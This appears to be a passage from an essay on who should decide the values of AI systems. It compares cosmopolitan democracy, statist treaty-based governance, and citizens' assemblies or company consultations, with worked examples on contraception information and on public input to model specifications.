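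Archibugi avoids this criticism because, according to Ulaş, he lets states leave unilaterally. But Ulaş also criticizes this freedom to leave, arguing that a system that allows it would need more goodwill than a world state. People who want to pay for a shared benefit still need assurance that others will pay too, which is why even close-knit countries make taxes compulsory. Rich countries first pledged 0.7% of their yearly output to foreign aid in 1970, and very few have ever met the target.

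How much this matters for AI depends on the rule. A country that requires chatbots to give accurate health information loses little if its neighbour does not. But if it requires expensive safety testing, developers may move to the neighbour, and then an alliance that any member can leave looks fragile.

Raffaele Marchetti, a political theorist who also wants global democracy, openly defends a final authority. In *Global Governance or World Federalism* (Marchetti 2006), he calls his model cosmo-federalism. It rests on a principle of freedom of choice, which he assesses by consequences, and it gives everyone in the world citizenship at several levels. In *Models of Global Democracy* (Marchetti 2012), he argues that anyone designing a global democracy must first settle who the people are. A model based on existing political communities excludes outsiders, and one based on stakeholders requires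 someone to decide who has a stake. In *A Matter of Drawing Boundaries* (Marchetti 2008), he therefore has an authority that includes all of humanity draw the jurisdictions.

His argument addresses what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the boundary problem. A group cannot vote on who should belong to it until somebody has decided who may vote. If everyone takes part, nobody can complain of exclusion. The world authority could leave most moral questions to states or towns. But a minority that disliked its division of powers would have no other body to turn to, and Archibugi feared that kind of concentration of power.

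### The problem of many majorities

In 1999 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a difficulty for cosmopolitan democracy that he called the problem of many majorities. If several democratic bodies govern the same people, each may have a majority behind it, and their decisions may be incompatible. By Archibugi's own figures for the UN, a majority of states and a majority of people could easily vote in opposite directions. No majority has an obvious claim to override the others, and a final authority can end the dispute without showing that the right side won.

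One reply is that ordinary democracies have the same problem and survive it. An American president and the two houses of Congress can each claim to represent the voters while disagreeing with one another, and the constitution sets out how to proceed. This works because Americans broadly accept the constitution and think of themselves as one people. Archibugi agreed that no global people exists yet, but he argued that institutions can help to create one, as they did among American colonists of different religions and backgrounds. This is plausible over a long period but less reassuring in the meantime, since even the United States fought a civil war over whether states could leave.

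Archibugi and Held offered another reply in *Cosmopolitan Democracy*. A world parliamentary assembly could suggest which group of people should decide a cross-border issue and assign weights where those concerned disagreed. Their example is the oil industry. Shareholders, employees, consumers and citizens of oil-producing countries all have a legitimate interest, but that does not settle how many votes each group should get. An assembly could at least choose the weights in public, though its choice would still reflect one particular majority. The choice would be different if the assembly's seats followed population instead of giving small countries extra weight.

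A more radical answer gives majorities less weight. Bohman, in *International regimes and democratic governance*, treats democratic legitimacy as equal access to political influence. People need a reasonable expectation that they can affect a decision through argument, but they do not need to control the result. On this view, officials should ask whether each body listened to the people its decision affects, and a majority that never listened to its opponents would have a weaker claim than its size alone would give it. This helps when one of the two processes was clearly unfair, but if both were fair, a developer still has two incompatible instructions.

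The replies therefore give good reasons to accept a procedure for settling conflicts, but they do not show which majority deserves to win, and perhaps no theory could.

### A conflict over contraception

In a hypothetical regional union with 100 million voters, parliament requires AI systems to give accurate information on contraception, and 60 million voters support the law. In one member state with 10 million voters, 7 million oppose it, and the national legislature forbids AI systems from giving this information. A nineteen-year-old in that country asks a chatbot how emergency contraception works.

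If the regional law applied everywhere, 60 million people would live under the rule they prefer. If the state could keep its ban, 64 million would, made up of 57 million supporters of the law in the other countries and 7 million opponents in this one. A simple count therefore favours an exception for the state. But the 3 million who lose from the exception include the young woman, who has far more at stake in her question than most of those who voted against her. Her opponents would answer that they also have a stake, in the moral character of their society. Archibugi wants to consider how strongly a decision affects people, which adds relevant information to the calculation but doesn't make it easier.

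None of the four theorists discussed such a case, so the following answers are inferences from their designs.

| Design | Who has competence | What a court would ask | What the system does while the case is pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archibugi | The body to which the constitution assigns the task, possibly both | Is this a rule about trade in services or about health and education? | Follows the court's interim order, if its mandate allows one |
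| Held | Both bodies, within the limits of basic rights | Does the ban violate the right to control fertility or to receive information? | Probably gives the information |
| Pogge | The unit with authority over this particular issue | Which issue is it? | Follows the unit that had authority before the dispute |
| Marchetti | The level that the world authority has chosen | Where did the world authority draw the boundary? | Follows the existing division of powers |

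Archibugi's court would have the hardest job. The regional parliament could say it was regulating a service sold across borders, the state could say it was making health policy, and both would be right. Unless the constitution gave one description priority, the judges would have to choose between them, and would in effect settle the moral dispute by ruling on competence. Pogge's design has the same weakness. Marchetti's judges would have the advantage of being able to refer an unclear boundary back to elected representatives, but a world majority might assign reproductive matters to states and leave the young woman without her answer.

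Judges deciding what should happen before a final judgment commonly ask which harm would be harder to undo. Emergency contraception works only within a few days, so a woman who waits for the judgment may already be pregnant. The state could object that information can't be taken back once a chatbot has given it. An interim order to keep answering seems more likely in all four designs, unless the state's competence is fairly clear. A more cautious court might let the developer apply the ban only inside that country, on condition that the chatbot tells users it is withholding something because of the law, so they could look elsewhere.

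If the court ruled against the state and the legislature refused to comply, Archibugi's design would allow the state to leave the union. Held's would not, but he would be very unlikely to use an international force to restore a chatbot's answers. In practice, both designs would rely on reputation and pressure from other members. The developer would probably obey whichever government could fine its local office or block its service.

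If the regional parliament imposed the ban and the state wanted chatbots to answer, Held's court would side with the state instead, because cosmopolitan democratic law protects the same right against a legislature at any level. Insofar as courts in the other three designs looked only at competence, they would rule for the same level as before, so the ban would stand if they had ruled for the region.

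## The case for national governments and treaties

In practice, the government with more power over the developer would probably decide the contraception dispute. Statists, who would leave political decisions to states and to agreements between them, find this less troubling than Held or Archibugi would. Voters elected many of the governments that have this power and can remove them, but they have no such control over any global body. Statists think each country should decide in its own law how AI systems may behave within its borders, and governments should negotiate treaties on whatever one country can't handle alone.

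The theorists with the best arguments for this view do not defend everything states do. Several want stronger international institutions, and two deny that an agreement gains authority merely because governments signed it.

### Why elections stop at the border

The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Moravcsik (2004) quotes his reasoning in *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?* Dahl argued that citizens find it notoriously hard to control their own government's foreign policy, even with parties and elections, and he saw no reason to expect them to do as well in a system shared with many other countries. They would need an international equivalent of national party competition, which he thought the scale and the distance from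 voters ruled out.

In a world parliament of 700 seats allotted by population, Brazil would have about eighteen and the Netherlands one or two. If that parliament decided how chatbots discuss assisted dying, Dutch voters would have almost no influence over the decision, although their country has had its own law on assisted dying for more than twenty years. Held would answer that subsidiarity keeps such questions away from a world parliament. That is a good answer, but it leaves the parliament with fewer decisions to make, which weakens the case for creating it.

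Archibugi thought that much of his disagreement with Dahl was about terminology. Dahl did not oppose making international organisations more open and accountable, and Archibugi wondered whether he would object to a parliamentary assembly at the UN. Archibugi preferred to ask whether a reform increases participation, rather than whether the result counts as democracy. This is sensible for many reforms, but whether a body is democratic matters when it tries to overrule an elected national parliament, because a body that is only open and accountable has a weaker claim to do so.

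The philosopher Will Kymlicka has a different reason for preferring national politics, which Brock (2011), in *Global Governance*, examines in detail. Kymlicka holds that people make sacrifices for others, and listen to them seriously, only when they trust them. He thinks this trust depends on a shared identity, which usually comes from a common language and history. Members of Greenpeace share an identity across borders, but they already agree about the environment, and democracy requires trust between people who disagree. Kymlicka accepts that the world needs international institutions, but he would have citizens control them indirectly, by debating at home how their government should act abroad.

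Brock replies that multilingual countries manage to deliberate, and that people need only an understanding of their common problem, a commitment to solving it and enough shared values. She mentions the international postal system and the effort to fix the Y2K computer bug, neither of which required a common identity. But in both cases nearly everyone wanted the same result, as they would with a common format for labelling AI-generated images. Assisted dying is harder because people disagree about values, so they may not share enough of them to meet Brock's third condition. Kymlicka's argument therefore seems strongest for the moral disputes that make AI values controversial, and weaker for technical standards.

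### Accountability through elected governments

International bodies might be legitimate even if voters can control only national governments, because those governments control the international bodies. Moravcsik defends this possibility by arguing that international organisations should be compared with established democracies as they actually work, where most people ignore most issues most of the time and legislatures hand many decisions to courts, central banks and expert agencies. Critics usually compare them with an ideal democracy of informed and active citizens, which no country has achieved.

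Moravcsik's test case was the European Union in 2004. It could spend only about 1.3% of the region's output, and it relied on national administrations to carry out nearly all its rules. A directive needed 70% to 100% of the weighted votes in the Council of Ministers, where ministers acted on instructions from their national governments, which could recall or re-instruct them at will. EU officials had the most independence in areas, such as central banking and constitutional law, that member states also shielded from elections at home. Moravcsik concluded that the EU was about as democratic as its members, although he thought its central bank was too independent.

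The same comparison gives a mixed result for AI. Democracies commonly let experts decide whether a medicine is safe, so they could reasonably let an international agency of experts test whether a model helps people make weapons. But they do not usually let officials decide whether doctors may help patients die. An international agency that set moral defaults for chatbots would be more independent than its national counterparts, so it would fail Moravcsik's test unless governments controlled it closely.

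Moravcsik also argued that interest in EU elections was low because the EU dealt mostly with issues voters cared less about. None of the five issues that most concerned Western European voters, including health care, education and taxes, was mainly an EU responsibility. AI could be an exception, since people may care more about what a chatbot tells their children than about technical trade rules. Moravcsik was cautious about extending his conclusion beyond Europe because it depends on national governments that are influential, democratic and competent.

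*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) sets a standard that also applies to institutions outside Europe. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue that an institution is legitimate when its officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and when the people subject to a rule have a reason to follow it, or at least not to interfere with it, that does not depend on liking that particular rule. An institution can meet this standard without being fully just. People disagree about justice, and if they supported only fully just institutions, they would have none with which to make progress.

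Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that state consent makes an institution legitimate, because a government that systematically violates its citizens' rights can't confer legitimacy by consenting. Consent by democracies counts for more. They treat its absence as a strong reason to presume that an institution is illegitimate, but they don't think democratic consent is enough. A weak democracy may have little choice about joining, the chain of delegation from voters to international officials is long, and democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners. They also reject global democracy as a requirement, because no worldwide public regularly debates common problems and there is no agreement that such a public should govern together.

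They propose three main criteria instead:

- *Minimal moral acceptability.* The institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights.
- *Comparative benefit.* It must provide something that people could not otherwise obtain, and no feasible and morally acceptable alternative should do significantly better.
- *Institutional integrity.* Its conduct must roughly match its stated procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme in Iraq, in which more than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

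The more fully an institution meets these criteria, the stronger its claim to legitimacy, though in an emergency it might fail one and still deserve support. An AI agency that promised to protect children everywhere but acted only on complaints from rich countries would fail the integrity criterion, even if every member were a democracy. An agency could meet all three criteria without direct elections. This helps statists, but only those willing to judge treaties by how they work as well as by who signed them.

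Binding treaties also give governments some influence over each other's policies in return for giving up some freedom over their own, as Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik point out in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism*. Brazilians cannot vote in American elections, but a treaty could commit the United States to regulating OpenAI in ways that Brazil had negotiated. The paper adds that international commitments can improve democracy at home. A small group with a lot at stake, such as an industry, can often capture policy from a large public whose members each have little at stake. A government that has promised other countries to regulate AI companies may find it easier to resist the companies' lobbying. Companies lobby treaty negotiators as well, though, and Keohane and colleagues acknowledge the left's complaint that firms have used trade organisations to protect their profits.

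How much international law the world needs depends on how much people in different countries affect one another. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argued that they did not yet affect one another enough for justice to require a common legal order that substantially erodes sovereignty. He thought international law could have some legitimacy because of the good it does, whether or not it was democratic. The number of people who use a chatbot is a poor measure of how much they affect one another, even though one company's chatbot now has more than a billion users. An answer about assisted dying given in Amsterdam does not affect a patient in São Paulo, provided the developer can give different answers in the two places. Instructions for a biological weapon could harm people in both cities wherever someone received them. Lefkowitz's argument for leaving matters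 to states therefore applies much better to assisted dying than to biological weapons.

### Human rights as a common minimum

Even if states settle most value questions, some limits should probably apply everywhere. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, looked for a basis for such limits in principles that people with different beliefs could each accept for their own reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Gabriel argued that developers should not try to find the true moral theory and build it into their systems, because reasonable people would still disagree with it, and a powerful technology that imposed it on them could become a form of domination.

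The most obvious option is for AI in each society to follow the principles of justice that the society endorses. Americans already apply a similar standard when they criticise software that recommends who should get parole for departing from the ideas of fairness behind their criminal justice system. Gabriel found this approach appealing but limited, for three reasons. First, some societies widely support oppressive practices, and governing a territory does not give anyone the right to use AI for whatever purpose they like. Second, even decent societies hold different values and come into conflict over them. Third, it may not be possible to divide advanced AI neatly by country. Governments have tried to shape the internet within their borders, but its basic design still affects how people use it everywhere.

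Gabriel therefore suggested human rights as a global minimum. Their supporters include people who think life is sacred, people who see rights as a contract between citizen and state, and people who value rights for reducing harm. He cites justifications from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Human rights are also part of international law. Statists would see this as a considerable advantage, because governments could apply rights they have already accepted without needing a new parliament to write them.

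The rights with the widest support settle the fewest cases. Gabriel observed that duties not to harm people have broad support but often give a designer no guidance on what to prioritise. Duties to provide goods and services give more guidance but have less support. Human rights also mainly concern how states treat individuals, so somebody has to work out what they require of a chatbot. The short list of rights that Buchanan and Keohane regard as uncontroversial contains physical security, liberty and subsistence. A national ban on chatbots discussing contraception would probably not violate that list, but would very likely violate the longer one in Held's cosmopolitan democratic law. The statist minimum is easier to agree on partly because it might not protect the nineteen-year-old's access to an answer.

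Agreement on wording can also conceal disagreement. Gabriel cites a study of 84 AI ethics documents, which converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but differed substantially on what these meant and to whom they applied. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. He concluded that it might be premature to speak of a global consensus on AI. In later work with the philosopher Geoff Keeling, he has focused on fair processes for choosing principles and on the need to justify AI systems to the people they affect. Governments could try to meet that standard, but cosmopolitans could also appeal to it.

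### What governments do now

China has the most explicit national rules on the values that AI output must respect. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity, as well as other content, such as discriminatory or violent material. In July 2025 President Trump used the US government's position as a customer, ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order did not regulate what companies sold to anyone else, though a developer might prefer to train one model for all its customers. The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly according to the risk they pose.

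These examples show that governments can set values for AI and that they disagree about which values to set. The Chinese rule on "core socialist values" also complicates the case for national governments, because Chinese voters cannot remove the government that made it.

International organisations produced 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, and national authorities produced 154, according to an inventory cited in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes the result as a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no central institution. Most of these arrangements were principles and recommendations. In 2021, for example, UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that is not binding on its members.

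The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, went further and drafted a binding treaty. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day. The convention binds only those that ratify it, and it takes effect only after five signatories have done so, including at least three Council members. Governments must apply it to their own use of AI, but they have some choice in how they address risks from private companies. China did not take part in the negotiations.

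Governments in other regions have relied on guidance. In July 2024, the African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy that encourages its members to develop AI suited to African needs, languages and values. The same year, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide for organisations that design or use AI.

The UN offers the only process open to every government. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance began in September 2025 and held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. During the session, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions. Secretary-General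 António Guterres also announced several initiatives, including an AI Child Safety Pledge. Hickok and colleagues see a growing convergence around human rights, but they work for a group that had proposed such a panel to the UN, so they have some stake in its success.

The Dialogue's co-chairs, diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They argued that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone", and child protection stood out among the recurring themes they identified. The next session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, where new co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the main obstacle: the Dialogue is legitimate because every country can take part, but agreement beyond the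 lowest common denominator gets harder as more countries do.

| Body or agreement | Who sits or decides | Who chose them | Whom it can bind | Whether it covers model behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, with companies, academics and civil society taking part | Each government chooses its own delegates | Nobody | Partly, mainly through child protection |
| UN scientific panel | Forty experts acting in a personal capacity | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Nobody | It assesses evidence and sets no rules |
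| Council of Europe convention | Governments that ratify it | National voters, where elections are free | Those governments, and companies through national law | In general terms, such as equality and privacy |
| African Union strategy | Member governments | National voters, where elections are free | Nobody | In general terms |
| ASEAN guide | Member governments | National voters, where elections are free | Nobody | As advice to organisations |

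Held would find little here that meets his five requirements. The Dialogue is as inclusive as his global assembly would be, but governments send the delegates and it cannot pass laws. Among the regional bodies, only the EU has a directly elected parliament with real legislative power. National legislatures choose the members of the African Union's Pan-African Parliament, and its role is mainly advisory. The UN has partly met his demand for more open agencies by inviting companies, academics and civil society to take part, but without a vote. Nobody has held a cross-border referendum on AI, and enforcement remains with national authorities.

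A statist could read the same table as describing a system at an early stage, since governments often begin with principles and later turn some of them into binding rules. But none of these bodies has yet addressed most of the questions that developers answer in their behaviour documents. They offer little guidance, for example, on whether a chatbot should take sides on abortion or how far it should follow local custom.

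### Outsiders and unelected governments

Cosmopolitans object first that the states where developers are based decide for everyone else. Chinese law, for example, can affect users abroad. In early 2025, DeepSeek's chatbot became known for refusing to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. It refused foreign users too, although the relevant measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A student in Nairobi who asked about 1989 had no say in either the law or the company's decision to apply it abroad.

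The statist can reply that Kenya is free to regulate or block the service, and to negotiate with China. As Keohane and colleagues argue, that is how countries ordinarily gain influence over foreign policies that affect them. But negotiation works best for governments that have something to offer. Buchanan and Keohane cite research on the trade talks of 1986 to 1994, in which poor countries' consent was nominal because their alternatives were unattractive. Kenya's market is small, so losing it would have little effect on a developer. The African Union's 55 members would have more leverage if they negotiated together, so the better statist answer to the first objection probably involves regional blocs. That brings it closer to Held, who also wanted stronger regional bodies, but with parliaments.

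A second objection is that some governments are unelected. When Archibugi wrote in 2004, about 120 states had elected governments, but several dozen others had governments that spoke for people who had not chosen them. Under Kymlicka's proposal, citizens control foreign policy through national debate, but many people live where such debate is dangerous. A chatbot that withholds political information may harm a dissident, and her own government may have asked for the information to be withheld. Archibugi and Held therefore wanted citizens to take part in world politics independently of their governments, and some campaigners now want a citizens' track at the UN.

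Statists could answer in two ways. They could count only the consent of democracies that respect rights, as Buchanan and Keohane suggest. This would avoid giving what they call "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies", but it would leave out China and many users of AI from Chinese developers. Or they could include every government and accept that some agreements will have a weak democratic basis. Buchanan and Keohane give this second answer some support, because they think powerful states generally threaten weaker ones less inside institutions than outside them. A treaty that includes China might protect the Kenyan student better than one limited to democracies that respect rights.

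Cosmopolitans face much the same choice. Elections to a world parliament would not be free in countries that have no free elections at home, so many of its members would represent governments. Brock's criticism of Kymlicka is harder to turn against cosmopolitans. She argues that national debate encourages people to ask what their own country will gain, and that this is why governments have often refused treaties that would benefit everyone. Elected representatives in a regional or global body would at least have to argue regularly with people from other countries. It is less clear that they would vote differently, since each would still depend on voters in one country to keep their seat.

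### What evidence would favour either side

Both positions rest partly on predictions, some of which researchers could test. If governments can protect outsiders, countries with no major developer should sometimes get what they ask for. For example, if OpenAI and DeepSeek changed their models in response to a joint demand from several African governments for better handling of medical questions in Hausa or Swahili, that would support the statist position. If developers changed their models only when the US, the EU or China acted, the cosmopolitan complaint would look much stronger. The New York session in May 2027 will be a smaller test of whether governments can agree on more than a lowest common denominator. They would do so by reaching a common understanding on what chatbots should do when a child mentions suicide, but not by endorsing human-centred AI again.

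Researchers could also compare what governments say in these negotiations with what their citizens think. Large gaps would be unsurprising in countries without free elections, and would confirm that those governments represent their people badly. The statist case would be weakened more by large gaps in democracies, because they would suggest that Dahl was right about how little voters control foreign policy and that Moravcsik's chain of accountability is too weak for moral questions.

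Cosmopolitans have to show that elected bodies above the state would do better. The European Parliament offers some evidence, because it and the Council of Ministers often vote on the same laws. If the Parliament regularly gave more weight to people outside the EU than national ministers did, that would support Held's model. If it favoured European voters as strongly as the ministers did, the case for relying on a regional parliament to protect outsiders would be weak, although a global one might still behave differently.

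The two sides will weigh this evidence differently. Brock distinguishes a conception of democracy based on agency, which values people's part in making decisions, from one that judges institutions by how well they serve people's interests. At the global level she often prefers the second. Someone who agrees with her could accept government by treaty if it reliably protected the student in Nairobi. Held's principle of autonomy also entitles the student to a share in the decision, so even very good results would not fully answer his objection.

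## The case for citizens' assemblies and company consultations

The student in Nairobi could take part in decisions about AI without voting for anyone. One way is a citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror a population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations or decisions. Another is for developers to consult the public directly and use the answers when they train their models. Neither needs a treaty or a world parliament, and developers have already tried consulting the public several times. But no major developer has given a public panel the final say over how its models behave.

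### An assembly drawn from the whole world

A lottery would give the Netherlands no more influence than an election would. Of 1,000 people drawn evenly from the world's population, about 28 would be Nigerian, 26 Brazilian and two Dutch. But someone chosen by lot, unlike an elected representative, has no voters at home to please, so she can change her mind after listening to a foreigner. In countries without free elections, a lottery might also reach people whom the government would never have sent. But these members would have to go home afterwards, and one who had criticised her government's censorship of chatbots might suffer for it.

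In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, propose such an assembly on the speed of AI development rather than the values of AI systems. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just called for a slower pace, but no company wants to slow down alone, and neither do the American and Chinese governments. Landemore and Tang compare this to the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters who stay together will catch a stag and eat for days. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects someone else to leave.

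An invented example shows why trust matters. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 3 to each side, racing is worth 2 whatever the other side does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Each side should then slow down if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. With good enough assurance, both could slow down without a world authority forcing them to. Landemore and Tang think assurance requires both verification and a witness that every party believes. Independent evaluators can do some of the verification, but the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust them. An assembly that represented humanity and was independent of companies and governments might be more credible.

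But if racing while the other side slowed down were worth 4, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, and no witness could change that. The proposal therefore depends on governments preferring shared safety to a temporary lead, and outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

This argument would not settle how a chatbot should discuss assisted dying. A month earlier, though, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had proposed a global AI constitution that could at least address such questions. AI companies would first use their own chatbots to ask very large numbers of people what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. This would produce a draft within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online, and could replace parts of it. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would meet,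 ideally alongside referendums, and send their conclusions to a global citizens' assembly convened by the United Nations. The global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the text.

The opening stage is the weakest, as Landemore partly concedes. It would reach only people who use the chatbots, and the models that summarised their answers would have their own leanings. She cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found some models more secular or more individualist than any society. A model like that might soften a Nigerian objection to assisted dying when summarising it. Landemore would break the results down by region and have the slower, human stages correct the draft, which would help only if those stages took place.

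The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign that would start with communities. It calls for them to hold their own assemblies on AI and for international negotiators to take account of these assemblies. Connected by Data, a British organisation, is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, Ugandan Women in AI and India's Digital Empowerment Foundation. The campaign launched a white paper around the time of the UN Global Dialogue in July 2026, which drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The campaign then sent the Dialogue's organisers recommendations for the next session and arranged workshops, online and in American cities, to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

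This is closer to cosmopolitan democracy than a single global panel would be, because people would begin in their own town and language. But diplomats could ignore whatever the assemblies sent them. One Project's *How to Make AI* goes much further, proposing a Global AI Assembly as part of a scheme in which the public would set AI's rules by deliberation and own governing stakes in powerful AI companies.

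### Why let the developer ask?

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, argue for letting companies organise public control of themselves because government action is crucial but not enough. Developers understand their systems better than regulators do and can act sooner. Some governments are undemocratic, and no single government has authority over all the companies, users and risks involved. They add that waiting for legislation would make public influence depend on the slowest institution in each country.

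Because developers train the models, they can also directly apply what they learn from a consultation. Landemore points out that they have two-way contact with more people at once than any government or international body has ever had. Over one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

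Companies also have selfish reasons to consult. Ovadya and colleagues argue that sharing some decisions costs a company much less than reacting to new regulation, an antitrust case or a collapse in public trust. This makes it more plausible that companies will volunteer. It also suggests that some will consult in the hope of avoiding stricter rules, so it matters how much power a consultation really transfers.

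Ovadya and colleagues devised the Democracy Levels framework to grade how far control has passed from a "unilateral authority", such as a developer, to a democratic process. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control passes in stages from the driver to the machine.

| Democracy level | What the public process does | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
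| L0 | Nothing | Write the rules alone |
| L1 | Advises, when the developer asks and on a question the developer chooses | Interpret the advice as it likes |
| L2 | Writes complete rules, which apply by default | Amend or veto them by a method fixed in advance |
| L3 | Writes binding rules | Refuse only what is infeasible or outside the agreed subject |
| L4 | Writes binding rules and starts automatically, for example before each new model | Act freely only outside the agreed subject |
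| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | Take part in a system of checks and balances |

These are levels of power, whereas the levels in Held's and Archibugi's theories are geographical. A town panel could have an L3 role while a global panel has an L1 role. A developer could also use several levels at once, such as L2 for decisions to release a model and L4 for the document that guides its training.

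A higher grade isn't always better, because if participants were badly informed or unrepresentative, making their decision binding could do more harm than ignoring it. Ovadya and colleagues therefore separately assess the quality of the process, the developer's ability to carry out the result, and the public's trust in it. A process's grade and its quality can differ. For example, Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms, which they grade L4, but it was not designed to represent the public.

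### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI system and to vote on each other's proposals. Researchers removed duplicates, adjusted the wording a little and trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compares this model with one trained on principles Anthropic had chosen. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the matter positively where the other model might refuse.

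The experiment showed that public input need not make a model worse. It could not test agreement between countries, since all the participants were American. It had little effect on the models people use. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic used one of the public's clauses, on respect for people with disabilities, to train a deployed model. They grade the exercise as arguably L1, and say it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided in advance how it would edit and accept the principles.

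OpenAI began by giving grants in 2023 to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of gathering public views. Landemore, who advised the program, thinks it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach would allow. Two years later OpenAI ran its own consultation on the Model Spec. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. Each saw between five and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible replies to each and gave reasons. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same replies according to the Model Spec.

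The participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a model then separately drafted changes to reduce the disagreement. A researcher reading the comments noticed, for instance, that participants cared about indirect signs of suicidal intent, a concern the automated method missed.

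OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some of the changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. The adopted changes altered a document that governs a widely used product, which is more than Anthropic's experiment achieved. But OpenAI also warned that the higher a rule ranked in its order of authority, the less likely it was to accept a change to it. The public therefore had the most influence over defaults and the least over the fixed rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override.

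The company kept the final decision because participants had judged each reply separately. Someone might have favoured erotica without considering children's safety, or a persuasive political message without imagining a million copies of it. This worry is sensible, but it supports a longer consultation at least as much as it supports internal review, because people can weigh children's safety if they have the time and evidence.

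A follow-up in January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), shows how opinions can disappear when an organiser combines them. It published about 15,000 criteria that the same participants had rated or written for judging replies. One request was for the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the reply to explain the Islamic context or discuss the drawbacks for women. A shorter version of the data keeps only highly rated criteria that fit together. For this request, it keeps gender equality and drops the Islamic context.

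Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. They offer both versions for measuring and debating models, not as rules. They tested both versions on 982 people, including 297 newcomers from 31 countries. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking in about three-quarters of comparisons, so they predicted the group's preferences much better than any one member's.

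### Where countries agreed and where they split

Meta has run the longest series of forums, mostly with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes one on harassment in virtual reality with more than 6,000 people in 32 countries. Meta's first forum on generative AI brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend online in October 2023. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*.

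The method, Deliberative Polling, measures people's opinions before and after they have read balanced material, argued in small groups and questioned experts. Another 1,108 people answered the surveys without deliberating, so that the researchers could tell whether the discussion had caused any change. Participants considered 38 proposals on matters such as whether a chatbot should seem human, say offensive things or have romantic relationships with users. Participants in each country deliberated separately in their own language, so Brazilians could learn from the report what Germans thought but could not try to persuade them.

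Across these projects, people agreed most clearly about openness and control. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* covers 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. They accepted that AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) could remember earlier conversations as long as users knew about it and could control it. In November 2025 Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum of 503 people from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, but became less wary if users had to approve the final step.

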